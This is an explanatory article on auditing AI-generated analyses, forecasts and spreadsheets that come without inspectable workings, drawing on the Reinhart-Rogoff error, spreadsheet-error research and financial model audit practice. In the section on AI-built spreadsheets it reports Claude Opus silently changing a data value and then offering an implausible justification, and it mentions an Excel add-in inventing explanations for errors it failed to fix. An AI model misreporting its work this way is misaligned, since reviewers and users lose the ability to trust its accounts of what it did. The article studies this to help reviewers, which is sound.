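# Auditing AI-generated analyses when there are no workings to inspect

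## What is missing when an AI returns only the result

Auditing an analysis means checking whether its result follows from its data, and whether the data and the method suit the question. Reviewers of budgets, valuations and research findings usually start from the workings, which are the inspectable steps between data and result, such as spreadsheet formulas, a script or intermediate tables. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce forecasts, valuations and statistical findings on request, and sometimes the user receives only a figure in a paragraph of prose. The figure may well be right, but a reviewer with nothing else to look at can't check it in the usual way. To find a substitute for the workings, the reviewer first has to identify what the workings were for.

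### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

A well-known example from economics, which did not involve AI, is the 2010 paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard. They took yearly figures for 20 advanced economies, sorted the years into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP, and averaged economic growth within each group. For 1946–2009 they reported growth of 4.1% a year in the lowest-debt group, 2.8% in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. The 2013 budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed cited the paper as its only evidence on how high public debt affects growth.

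Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce these averages and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online with full source notes, but Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, explain that the posted files did not give the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. Herndon's failure proved very little at first. Robert Pollin, one of the two professors he was working with, assumed that a student who disagreed with eminent economists must be wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). On 4 April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent over their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Pollin and Michael Ash published a critique online eleven days later.

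A formula meant to average lines 30 to 49 stopped at line 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The average of the remaining fifteen countries looked just like an average of all twenty. Reviewers call this a silent error, meaning a wrong result that looks normal and gives no sign that anything failed.

Before April, either side could have caused the mismatch. Once the spreadsheet was available, anyone could find the faulty formula and calculate the corrected result. Seven countries remained in the high-debt group, with average growth of 2.9, 2.4, 1.0, 0.7, −7.9, 2.4 and −2.0%. These add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives the published −0.1%. The faulty formula removed only Belgium, at 2.6%, from this group, because Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90% of GDP and the calculation already lacked the high-debt years of Australia and Canada. Adding Belgium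 back gives a total of 2.1 over eight countries, or an average of 0.3%. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) give the same corrected figure in *Errata*.

Herndon and his colleagues put the proper average at 2.2%, so the formula error accounts for only a small part of the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from choices the two sides disagree about. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country first and then averaged the countries. New Zealand had a single high-debt year in their sample, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted for as much as Britain's 19 years at 2.4%. Their sample also lacked New Zealand's figures for 1946 to 1949, and the country grew very fast in three of those four years. Herndon and his colleagues recalculated the average under each combination. The formula error, the excluded years and the country weighting each lower the average from 2.2% to 1.9% on their own, but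 the exclusions and the weighting together lower it to 0.3%, an interaction nobody could have worked out from the published averages.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics*, admitted the calculation error and rejected the other charges. They pointed out that their median estimates, which outliers barely move, were close to their critics' own, and they quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no obvious advantage in the critics' weighting. They partly conceded the point about New Zealand. Their errata add 1948 and 1949 to the postwar sample as a coding correction, which raises average growth at high debt to 1.0% with the original growth series, or to 2.0% with another series that dates the country's boom and bust differently. Herndon and colleagues allow that 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand,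 since successive years in one country are not independent evidence. Both sides accept the formula error. Having the spreadsheet could not settle the weighting, which is a matter of judgement, but it let both sides argue over the same numbers.

### How AI products arrive at a number

Whether a reviewer of AI output can do what Herndon did depends on how the product made the number.

In the simplest case, the model writes the number directly, as it writes any other word. No calculation takes place outside the model, so the only record is text, consisting of the figure, perhaps an explanation, and perhaps written reasoning that the product may hide or summarise. Excel's COPILOT function works this way. It sits in a cell like any formula, but it sends an instruction and a range of cells to a language model and displays the reply. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* page advises against using it for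 numerical calculations and warns that the results may change over time even when the arguments stay the same. Users can prevent this by pasting the result in as a fixed value, but the cell then contains no record that a model produced it.

Alternatively, the model writes a program and runs it. That program fully counts as workings, because running it produced the number. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT writes and runs Python code for "some" data-analysis tasks, and that users should review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on the result. But users normally see the answer rather than the code. Coursera describes a "View analysis" button at the end of a ChatGPT response, which opens the code. In Excel's chat pane, according to Microsoft's *Get direct answers to your data analysis questions*, the user gets a direct answer and sometimes a block of code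 to expand. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* says Claude handles the technical implementation "behind the scenes", while Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says users will get readable summaries of Claude's actions and a way to review what it did.

Leaving the checking to the user is awkward. OpenAI's *Use ChatGPT for data analysis* (2025) recommends the product to people without advanced technical skills, then advises them to review the generated code or output tables carefully. Many of those people cannot read Python. If they pass on the answer without the code, a colleague who could have read the code may never see it.

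The environment in which the code ran may also be deleted. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can have the code run in a container, a temporary virtual machine. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation says that a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and that OpenAI then permanently discards its data. Any intermediate table that nobody downloaded is lost, even if the developer has kept the code.

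Tools that put formulas into a workbook are the closest to older practice. Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot can all do this, and the formulas stay in the file, where a reviewer can read them. The history of who changed what, and on whose instructions, tends to be lost. Copilot highlights its edits on the grid, but Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) explains that the highlights clear when Copilot's turn ends, and Microsoft says elsewhere that Excel saves the changes automatically. Claude also highlights the cells it updates, and Anthropic's help article *Use Claude for Excel* describes a "Claude Log" tab that users can switch on to list its actions. Anthropic's product documentation, also titled *Use Claude for Excel*, says that the chat history is stored only in the user's browser and that a company's ordinary audit logs exclude these sessions, although a separate compliance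 interface now covers them for some corporate customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* says that spreadsheet conversations are also kept separate from the main chat history.

A single workbook can mix these methods. Claude can run a program that creates a workbook with working formulas, and Copilot may use Python in the middle of an edit without being asked. The numbers in an .xlsx file therefore may not have come from formulas.

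### Workings that never existed, went missing or do not match

A bare number looks the same on the page whatever the reason for its bareness, but the right response differs.

Sometimes the model wrote the number directly, without any workings. Asking for them is then a mistake, because the model will usually generate a plausible calculation that it did not use to produce the number. The reviewer has to check the number against independent evidence, or have someone recalculate it and record the steps.

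In other cases workings did exist, but nobody kept them or the reviewer never received them. The reviewer should then ask for them. Herndon was in this position until April 2013, when he received the workings on request. With an AI product, the request should come early, while the conversation is open and the files can still be downloaded. If the code survives but the environment has expired, someone can run the code again on the same data. If neither survives, the reviewer should treat the result like a number that the model simply wrote.

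The most troublesome case is when the reviewer receives workings that did not produce the result. For example, a workbook may contain a sheet of formulas beside a headline figure that somebody pasted in from a chat. Microsoft notes that Copilot sometimes returns a static table that the user can insert into a sheet but cannot refresh, so it does not update when the underlying data change. An explanation that a model writes after giving its answer has a similar weakness. *Using the Claude add-in for Excel* (Stirk, 2026) mentions a few invented explanations for circular references that the add-in had failed to fix. Such workings are in one respect worse than none, because a reviewer who checks them carefully and finds no mistake may conclude that the result is sound, even though the check did not test the result.

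A few questions usually settle which case applies:

1. Did a formula or a program calculate this number? In a workbook, click on the cell, which will hold a typed value, a call to a language model or ordinary arithmetic. In a chat, look for code attached to the answer. It is better to ask the person who ran the analysis than to ask the model, whose account of its own method is one more piece of generated text.
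2. If a program calculated it, who has the code, the input file and the output? "Nobody" is an answer, and so is "the vendor will not release them".
3. Does running that code, or recalculating that workbook, give the number in the report? If it gives a different one, the reviewer may be holding an earlier version, or workings that belong to something else.
4. If an input changes, does the headline figure move? A pasted value will not.

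When nobody can answer the first question, the prudent assumption is that no workings ever existed.

### Kinds of error

Even complete workings do not contain every error a reviewer should worry about. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) sorts 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. Several categories concern leaks, fraud and poor governance, but 71 of the failures were mistakes in formulas, data entry or moving data. Six kinds of error are enough for reviewing an analysis.

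| Kind of error | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | An input value is false. | Thorne and Collins recount how an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss in 1995. |
| Wrong selection of data | The values are true, but the analysis uses the wrong years, rows or groups. | Herndon and colleagues object that the debt study lacked New Zealand's figures for 1946–49. |
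| Wrong method | The procedure does not suit the question, however well someone carries it out. | Herndon and colleagues say this of the country weighting, and Reinhart and Rogoff deny it. |
| Omission | Something that bears on the result never enters the analysis. | The 2026 Hobart Cup, a horse race, came out about 37 metres short because, as Thorne and Collins report, the spreadsheet of barrier positions lacked unwritten knowledge of the real starting point. |
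| Wrong calculation | The formula or code does not carry out the chosen method. | Reinhart and Rogoff's formula stopped five lines early. |
| Wrong transfer into the report | A correct figure changes on its way into the summary or the text. | New Zealand's −7.6% became −7.9% when Reinhart and Rogoff copied it to their summary sheet. |

Workings help much more with some kinds of error than others. A reviewer can find a wrong calculation by reading the formula and a wrong transfer by comparing two cells. Finding wrong data requires checking the original source, recognizing a wrong method requires knowing the subject, and an omission has no line in the workings to check.

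Whether an error is one of selection or calculation depends on what the analyst intended. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula left out five countries, which looks like a bad selection of data, but they had meant to include them, so the error was in the calculation. AI products can make a similar error. OpenAI cautions that a file may upload successfully and still be too large or too complex for ChatGPT to analyse in full. If ChatGPT processed only the first part of a ledger, its total would look like a total for the whole ledger. A reviewer who has the code and its output can count the rows that were included, but a reviewer who has only the total needs another source for what it should be.

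## How many errors analyses contain and how many reviewers find

A reviewer who obtains the spreadsheet or the code still has to find the mistakes in it. Researchers have run experiments on this for about forty years, mostly with spreadsheets, and have found that reviewers miss many of the mistakes. These results are relevant to analyses that arrive without workings because they indicate how much the workings would have helped the reviewer.

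### Errors people make when they build a spreadsheet

The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that contain an original error, not counting cells that are wrong only because they use a number from another wrong cell. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected research on human error since the 1990s. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he reports an average rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Programmers have similar error rates, with between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines faulty in four large collections of industrial code inspections. Panko concludes that spreadsheet errors come from human fallibility rather than the software, because people make mistakes at similar rates in any work of similar difficulty.

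When a result depends on many formulas, an error rate of even a few per cent per formula makes at least one error likely. If each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 18% in ten formulas and about 87% in 100 (1 − 0.98^100). At Panko's average error rate of 3.9%, the chance in 100 formulas is 98%. Even if people got 99.5% of their formulas right, it would be 39%. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives a table of such probabilities, counting only formulas that somebody wrote from scratch and leaving out copies.

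The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. Someone who misunderstands depreciation will probably get several formulas wrong. Such clustering leaves more spreadsheets free of errors than the calculation predicts, and puts more errors in the rest. Still, the prediction fits the results of long inspections. Panko lists 85 working spreadsheets that inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, examined for several days each, finding errors in 94%. Organisations that pay for such inspections may be submitting their more worrying spreadsheets, so the figure may not hold for spreadsheets in general.

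Many of the errors are omissions. They made up 31% of the errors in one experiment that Panko ran with a colleague, and 53% in another, where participants had to price the building of two walls. The instructions mentioned crews of two working three eight-hour days, and participants forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Panko attributes this to overloaded memory, and the high share to a quirk of the task's wording.

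### How many errors reviewers find

Inspection means reading every formula or line of the workings to look for errors. Experimenters measure how well it works by planting a known number of mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many each reviewer finds. The share found is the detection rate.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students of management information systems a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to stop them rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in twenty groups of three, and the groups found 83%. No group found an error that none of its members had already found alone, and one group missed an error that a member had found. Combining the members' individual lists would apparently have worked just as well as meeting.

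If each of three reviewers had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, all three would miss only about 5% of errors (0.37³), and together they would find about 95%. The groups found only 83%, which means their members tended to miss the same errors. A fourth reviewer with the same training and method would therefore add less than one might hope, and a different kind of check may add more.

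Other experiments found similar detection rates. In Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, 113 business students found only about half of the eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. By 2016 Panko had counted nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in all and an average detection rate of 60%.

Errors vary widely around that average. In 2004 Warren Anderson asked 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, to look for 15 seeded errors in a spreadsheet, and separately ran eleven checking programs on it. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reproduces his results, some of which follow.

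| Seeded error | Found by people | Flagged by software |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula contains the number 25 instead of cell C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

People averaged 37% and the programs 27%. No participant found every error, and the easiest one still escaped 42% of them.

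Panko's own rough estimates of the share of errors found are 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for modelling errors, where the builder has misunderstood the requirements or left out a component. Anderson's results don't fit the first estimate well, since experienced users caught only a third of the typing errors in the data. They fit the last estimate better than they seem to, because a reviewer can read a formula that leaves out a variable but has nothing to read when nobody thought of a cost.

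Seeded errors have a weakness as evidence, because the people who plant them tend to choose errors that are simple to define. So Aurigemma and Panko repeated the exercise with natural errors, giving students income statements that other students had built, mistakes included, for an earlier study. The students detected these errors at rates comparable to those for seeded errors. The programs did much worse than before. On 44 spreadsheets with 97 errors, Aurigemma and Panko found Excel's own error checker and a commercial product called Spreadsheet Professional "almost useless", although the students judging them were told to give the software the benefit of the doubt. Detection rates for seeded errors therefore seem to carry over to real errors for human reviewers but not for software.

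According to Panko, an experiment that Galletta's group published in 1993 found that experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but caught no more errors. Reviewers also overestimate how well they have done. The students in Panko's 1999 experiment were overconfident when they inspected alone, and in a later survey he reports that every study of the question has found overconfidence. He attributes this to people remembering the errors they caught and having no way to count the ones they missed. A reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is therefore poor evidence about how many errors remain.

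If one reviewer finds and corrects 60% of the errors in the spreadsheet with 100 formulas and a 2% error rate, without introducing any, the error rate falls to 0.8%. The chance that at least one error remains is then 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. With the 83% that groups of three achieved, it is about 29%. These calculations assume that every error is equally easy to find, so they overstate the benefit of review if the hardest ones to find matter most.

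### Errors in spreadsheets that organisations use

Many errors do no damage. To find out how many do, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations: two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. The developers volunteered the spreadsheets and completed a survey about the purpose and design of each. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately. They used Spreadsheet Professional to map the sheets and flag suspicious cells, then read every unique formula and most of the copied ones. They pooled the errors they suspected, asked the developer to confirm them, corrected the confirmed ones, and recorded how much an important output changed.

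The researchers raised 381 issues. The developers confirmed 117 of them as errors, in 16 spreadsheets, and the other nine spreadsheets had none. (One sentence in the paper misprints the total as 177, but the paper counts 47 errors with no effect and 70 with some.) More than two thirds of the suspicions turned out to be poor practice or nothing wrong. The auditors learned this only by talking to the developers, and a reviewer of an AI-generated analysis often has nobody comparable to ask. In an earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, without access to developers, the same team had sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong.

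Most of the 117 errors had small effects. Of the 66 whose effect could be expressed as a percentage change, 47 changed the output by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error in money terms exceeded $100 million. Many of the errors with no effect were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, which happened to hold the same value as the right one. These errors affect the output only if somebody changes one of the two inputs.

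The errors were also clustered. The average was between four and five per spreadsheet, but two spreadsheets at one organisation had 44 and 22 of the 117 errors, while all five from a small consulting company had none. Powell and colleagues saw no sign that organisations took more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets assigned staff in a medical practice, and some of the worst calculated tax liabilities in the billions.

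The audit probably missed some errors. Powell's team first used a program to pick out suspicious cells, and the same program did badly on natural errors in Aurigemma and Panko's experiment. That criticism applies less to the formula-by-formula reading that followed. But even if two readers each find 60% of the errors, and miss them independently, 16% remain, so the 117 confirmed errors are best taken as a minimum. Panko's standard for inspection is also stricter. It follows a software engineering method in which a team first learns what the program is for, then reads only about a hundred statements in a session of at most two hours, because people get worse at finding errors when they read for longer. His list of 85 intensive inspections leaves out the Powell audits. The 94% in Panko's list and the 64% here (16 of 25) may differ because the audit missed errors, or because the spreadsheets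 were different.

The input data in most spreadsheets had no documentation, and Powell and colleagues saw no practical way to check it. They also could not detect a badly formulated problem or a misused model by reading formulas, and thought these errors might be the most consequential of all.

Public failures make it easier to see which kinds of mistake do serious harm. The 71 ordinary mistakes among the 121 cases in Thorne and Collins's collection divide into 35 in formulas and logic, 19 in data entry and 17 in moving data, and all three kinds appear in every period from 1995 to 2026. Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because of one wrongly entered date. Virginia's alcohol authority ran a lottery in which somebody had sorted only part of a list of more than 40,000 entries. In 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105 million of state education money instead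 of $25 million, because a row had shifted in an Excel file. The county didn't need the formulas to discover the error, because it noticed that it had received far too much money.

The collection can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use over those years. Thorne and Collins add that it leaves out errors that drew no attention, mistakes that someone caught in time, and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. They think a mistake usually enters the collection because an important decision rested on it, and seldom because the mistake was large. The figure of 71 cases out of 121 therefore applies only to errors that became scandals.

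### Errors in spreadsheets that AI builds

These rates may not apply to a language model, which does not get tired or forget a number the way a student does. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, tried Anthropic's Excel add-in on five business problems from university teaching. The problems ran from 130 to 1,420 words and contained between 9 and about 100 data values. The prompts were short requests, such as for a complete business analysis with formulas. Generations of students had worked on most of these problems, so Grossman and Hsu had models they trusted. They compared the add-in's outputs with those of their models, changed some inputs and compared again, and briefly checked that the formulas were there and made sense.

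Sonnet and Opus, the two stronger versions of Claude, built correct models for all five tasks, but Haiku, the lightest, sometimes made glaring errors. One of the five was the wall-pricing task in which Panko's participants repeatedly forgot the crew, the days or the hours. Grossman and Hsu and their students had given that problem to language models dozens of times, so it may have been in Claude's training data. But the add-in also did well on an exercise that, as far as they know, was new to every model.

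Opus made its one error on the longest problem, a teaching case about a power company, where it changed one of the data values. The optimal result differed from the correct one in the sixth significant digit, which on a total of $12 million would be a few hundred dollars. That is too little to matter to a manager, and anyone without the correct answer would have had no reason to suspect an error. When Grossman and Hsu asked for the reason, Opus replied that the change made the optimisation numerically more stable. Grossman, an expert in optimisation, does not believe this, but a reader without that training might have accepted it. The two suspect that the model invented the data value and then an excuse for it, but they could not prove this without an investigation that would fill another paper.

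AI models do worse on larger workbooks. A team from Renmin University of China and several companies built *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a set of 321 tasks drawn largely from real financial reports and company filings. The tasks include filling in missing parts of a financial model, repairing a workbook in which experts have planted errors, and producing templates or charts. The average task involves about 12 worksheets and nearly 600 cells to change. Except for charts, a task counts as solved only if every cell in the finished workbook is right, including those that should have stayed the same. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.89% overall.

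On the financial modelling tasks, the same model got 89.69% of the target cells right but solved only 34% of the tasks. The benchmark also counts cells that are wrong only because they depend on another wrong cell, and one bad reference near the top of a workbook can spoil hundreds, so having about 10% of cells wrong does not mean a cell error rate of 10%. The errors were all in the unsolved tasks, where the model got an average of about 84% of the target cells right. In one of these tasks, the formulas were correct by the textbook, with book value per share as equity divided by shares, but they referred to the wrong rows of the workbook, and only 4.1% of the target cells were right.

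The repair tasks resemble a reviewer's job because the instructions don't give the location or type of the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired 12% of the workbooks and got half of the target cells right. This second figure isn't comparable to the 60% of errors that human inspectors find, because it measures repaired cells rather than detected errors. Surprisingly, the hardest errors included those that Excel marks with a code such as #REF!, where the best model got only 22% of the target cells right.

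These scores date from March 2026. Zhang Zhifeng (2026) reports in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* that by September an agent made for WPS, a Chinese office suite, led the benchmark with 50.86%, ahead of the Claude, OpenAI and Google models in the original test. Newer general models have also improved on similar work. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), agents build financial models that would take a human expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 led it in October with 76.67%. Scores run higher on this test because it gives partial credit. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.62% on it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.68% on SpreadsheetBench 2. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of financial analysts' research tasks, with 69.47%.

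When Claude Fable 5.1 built Excel workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numerical values. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right input cells, even if a wrong input makes it compute a wrong value. A reviewer who inspected such a workbook formula by formula could approve nearly all of it and sign off a wrong valuation.

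Grossman and Hsu's results are consistent with the benchmarks. A strong model can build a correct one-sheet analysis from a page of text, but it will often get something wrong in a workbook with fifteen linked sheets. The tests do not measure a cell error rate for AI the way Panko's studies did for people, so nobody can yet say whether an AI-built spreadsheet contains more original errors than a human-built one of the same size.

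### Analysts checking AI work

Well before these products appeared, Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by ChatGPT's code-running feature (*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, 2024). Each participant imagined that an intern had used the tool and was unsure of the answer. Participants could read the explanation and the code, and could also open the data at every intermediate step, which the ordinary product did not allow. The researchers selected ten analyses for the main part of the study, eight of which contained real errors by the tool.

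The code ran without trouble in these cases, but its answers were wrong. Asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, the tool missed those listed under "Nivea Men". Asked how many items had been returned in a month, it counted units instead of distinct products. In another task, it treated a column that only marked the year 2021 as a hotel's ranking in that year. A reviewer can learn what each program did by reading the code carefully, but has to know how the shop labels its brands or what the column means to recognize the error.

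Most participants began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done, and turned to the data once something looked odd. Those reading the code often opened a table to see what a step had done, and those studying the tables went back to the code to explain a strange value. The study was qualitative and gives no detection rate. Participants were probably at their most alert, because the first exercise contained a deliberate error to put them on their guard. The models behind such tools have improved greatly since, so the particular mistakes are out of date. Reviewers probably still start from the procedure, which they can't do when they have only a result.

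Later work suggests that people's general impression of an AI-built spreadsheet is a poor guide to its quality. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026) ranked 16 models by which of their spreadsheets people preferred. Experts who reviewed the finance spreadsheets found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow good financial practice.

### Reviewing with and without the formulas

In one of the older experiments, Galletta and colleagues tested whether missing formulas make errors harder to find. They divided 113 students into five groups. Four received an ordinary spreadsheet, on paper or on screen, with or without access to the formulas. The fifth received a printout with each formula in small type under its value. Students with paper found more errors than those with only a screen, though they took longer. Access to the formulas made no discernible difference to how many errors students found.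 The printout with formulas did not help them find errors either, although it seemed to reduce false alarms.

Formulas may still help reviewers, even though the experiment did not detect a benefit. Everyone in it missed about half of the errors, so the students with formulas may not have made good use of them, and with about twenty people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The spreadsheet also fitted on one page, where a reader can find a wrong figure by adding up a column or working out a growth rate, without seeing the formula behind it. This is impractical with fifteen sheets and a thousand formulas. Some errors also leave the numbers unchanged. Powell's team, for example, found formulas that took a value from the wrong cell when the right cell held the same figure. A reviewer can find such errors only by reading the formula or by changing the inputs and checking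 the results.

Still, the experiment suggests that finding errors doesn't depend only on having the workings. Reviewers seem to catch many errors because they know roughly what the figures should be. Sutter County caught its $80 million error that way, and Grossman and Hsu caught the altered data value because they already had the right answer. The inspection experiments also barely address whole classes of error, especially omissions and misunderstandings of the problem, which formulas do little to reveal.

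These experiments don't show how far this carries over to a bare AI result, because none of them measured how many errors a person finds from one number. The students without formulas still had a page of figures to check against one another, but someone who receives a single forecast in a chat reply does not.

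## How financial models are audited and which steps need the formulas

A financial model is a spreadsheet that forecasts the cash, debt and profits of a project such as a toll road or wind farm. Lenders commonly want an outside firm to check the model before they commit their money. Much of the check requires the formulas, but some of it doesn't, and a reviewer who has only an AI system's result can still do that part.

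### A model audit from start to finish

Croll's *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (2007) describes model auditing in the City of London, where deals range from hundreds of millions of pounds into the billions. The auditors usually receive the model a few days before the deal is due to complete, and the deal cannot complete until they finish. They first learn which sheets the model has, how the sheets link, and which outside databases feed them. *Financial Model Review* (2025), a training presentation from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, has a longer list for this stage, which says reviewers should identify the key outputs, check that the model separates actual figures from forecasts, chart the results to look for odd trends, and recalculate the whole file so that the numbers on the screen are current.

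The auditors then divide the model among several reviewers, who read every distinct formula. Croll puts the number of distinct formulas at 1,000 to 10,000 or more, and the review time at 25 hours to many hundreds. If the shortest reviews are of the smallest models, reviewers have about a minute and a half for each formula in those models. They check that each formula refers to the right cells, uses consistent units, gives results with the right sign and has no numbers typed into it. They pay particular attention to ranges that overlap or, as in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, leave out cells they should include. They may tick off each cell on a printed map of the workbook. They also read and run any macros, which are small programs stored in the workbook.

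The auditors then do a high-level review, comparing the model with the deal and with accounting rules. They check that the balance sheet balances, that no assets depreciate below zero, and that revenues and costs follow production. They go through the term sheet, which sets out the conditions of the loan, and match the model's inputs to the documents they came from. They also trace from the documents to the model to find anything the developer left out.

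Some errors at this level can be found from the results, without the formulas. Project loans often require the borrower to keep a reserve for future repayments, and one common error that Forvis Mazars lists is a model that shows payments to the owners before the reserve is full. Anyone who has the loan agreement and the yearly balances can spot this.

The auditors then do sensitivity runs, in which they change a few important inputs, such as interest rates, costs or the start date, one at a time and in combination, and check how the results respond. According to Croll, errors still turn up at this late stage. A model can give the right answer for the expected case but fail when construction is delayed, for example because the modelled loan does not start when it should.

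Auditors report errors to the developer rather than correcting the model themselves. The developer then sends back a new version, and this may happen many times. Croll says that any change made during the high-level review requires another low-level review, often with software that finds the differences between versions. The model audit firm Operis collects its findings in an issues report, ranks them by severity, and describes them by their effect on cash flow and returns. The report also lists the auditing tasks that the firm's staff have not yet done.

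At the end, the firm assembles enough documentation to prove, in court if necessary, that it carried out every agreed check. In its final report, the firm may state only that it performed certain procedures, or it may also state that the model is free of material error, meaning any error large enough to change a decision based on the model. The firm identifies the exact file in the report by name, date, time and size. The firm and the client agree a limit on the firm's liability before the work begins, though Croll says liability is sometimes unlimited.

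Operis' *Model audit the why and the how* describes a formal audit that checks the whole model, matches every assumption to the project documents, tests the lenders' sensitivities and reviews several versions before the firm signs an opinion letter. Operis typically accepts liability of £5 million to £10 million for that letter. It also sells a cheaper high-level review, which covers selected areas of one revision of the model and carries no such liability. Neither service judges whether the deal is good. Buyers have to read the scope closely because nobody regulates the title "model auditor", as Forvis Mazars' *Credible model audit for the AI era* points out. Forvis Mazars wants model auditors to follow ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on information other than historical accounts.

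### How much the formula reading contributes

Croll cites Panko for the view that cell-by-cell inspection is almost the only systematic way to find errors. Forvis Mazars' *Professional model audit* cites Panko for the finding that inspection catches only about half of errors. The firm relies mainly on a shadow model, a second version of the calculation built separately, and uses inspection as a supplement.

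Operis likewise prefers to reproduce the client's financial statements by a different method. It gives the example of a cost that the model deducts twice, in two cells on different sheets. Each formula looks right, and if different people review the two sheets, both may miss the duplication.

The accounting firm BDO reads every cell and also recalculates key results. BDO's *Financial Modelling & Assurance Services* (2024) warns that rebuilding a model is not enough to catch latent errors, such as the formulas Powell's team found that took the right value from the wrong cell.

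All these firms are advertising their own methods, and none supports its preference with a measured detection rate. But Operis and BDO are both right about their examples, and the two kinds of error matter in different situations. A double deduction makes the current result wrong, while a latent error does no harm until somebody changes an input. In project finance somebody will, because the parties often use the audited model to enforce the terms of a loan for twenty years or more. A reviewer without formulas has some chance of finding the double deduction but will probably miss the latent error. That may be acceptable for a figure that supports a single decision, but not for a model that people will go on using.

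### Which steps survive without the formulas

The table takes the steps in order and splits the high-level review in two, because its halves need different materials.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Possible without formulas? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | Omissions and wrong selection of data, where they show in the layout or in odd trends | In part. A reviewer can list the inputs and chart the outputs, but cannot trace the links between them. |
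| Formula-by-formula review | Wrong calculation, including latent errors | No |
| Matching inputs to source documents | Wrong data, wrong selection of data, omissions | Yes, if somebody has listed the inputs |
| Checking results against contracts and accounting rules | Wrong method, omissions, some wrong calculations | Yes, if the results are detailed enough |
| Sensitivity runs | Wrong calculation, wrong method, inputs with no effect on the result | Only if somebody can run the model again |
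| Correction and re-review | Corrections that failed, and new errors that they introduced | Only if somebody can run the model again, and then only by comparing results |
| Final report | Wrong transfer into the report, and reliance on the wrong version | Yes, though the reviewer can identify only the inputs and the result |

Two of the steps marked "yes" depend on how much the AI system returned. If it returned a projected balance sheet for each of twenty years, a reviewer can check whether hundreds of figures agree with one another. These accounting checks can't be done on a single valuation in a chat reply. Asking for the full yearly figures and a list of inputs before the analysis begins therefore makes more of the audit possible, even without the formulas.

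To auditors, a sensitivity run means running the same formulas again with a changed input. If a vendor keeps its spreadsheet secret but will enter a different interest rate on request, the same formulas produce both results, so the difference between them comes from the rate. A chatbot given the same request with a new rate may choose another method, and the reviewer then cannot tell whether the rate or the method changed the result. A sensitivity run is therefore possible only with a saved program or workbook.

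### Three ways to audit an estimate

Auditors of company accounts also have to judge figures that nobody can measure exactly, such as the losses a bank expects on its loans. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes the standard for auditing these estimates. IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)* requires the auditor to use at least one of three approaches:

1. obtain evidence from events that happen before the date of the audit report;
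2. test how management made the estimate;
3. develop the auditor's own figure or range.

Testing how management made the estimate is the approach that needs the workings, because auditors can't do any of its checks from the final figure alone. They have to establish that the calculations follow the stated method and are accurate, and that the data and assumptions remain intact as the method is applied. If the modelling is complex, auditors who choose this approach also check whether its design suits the purpose of the measurement.

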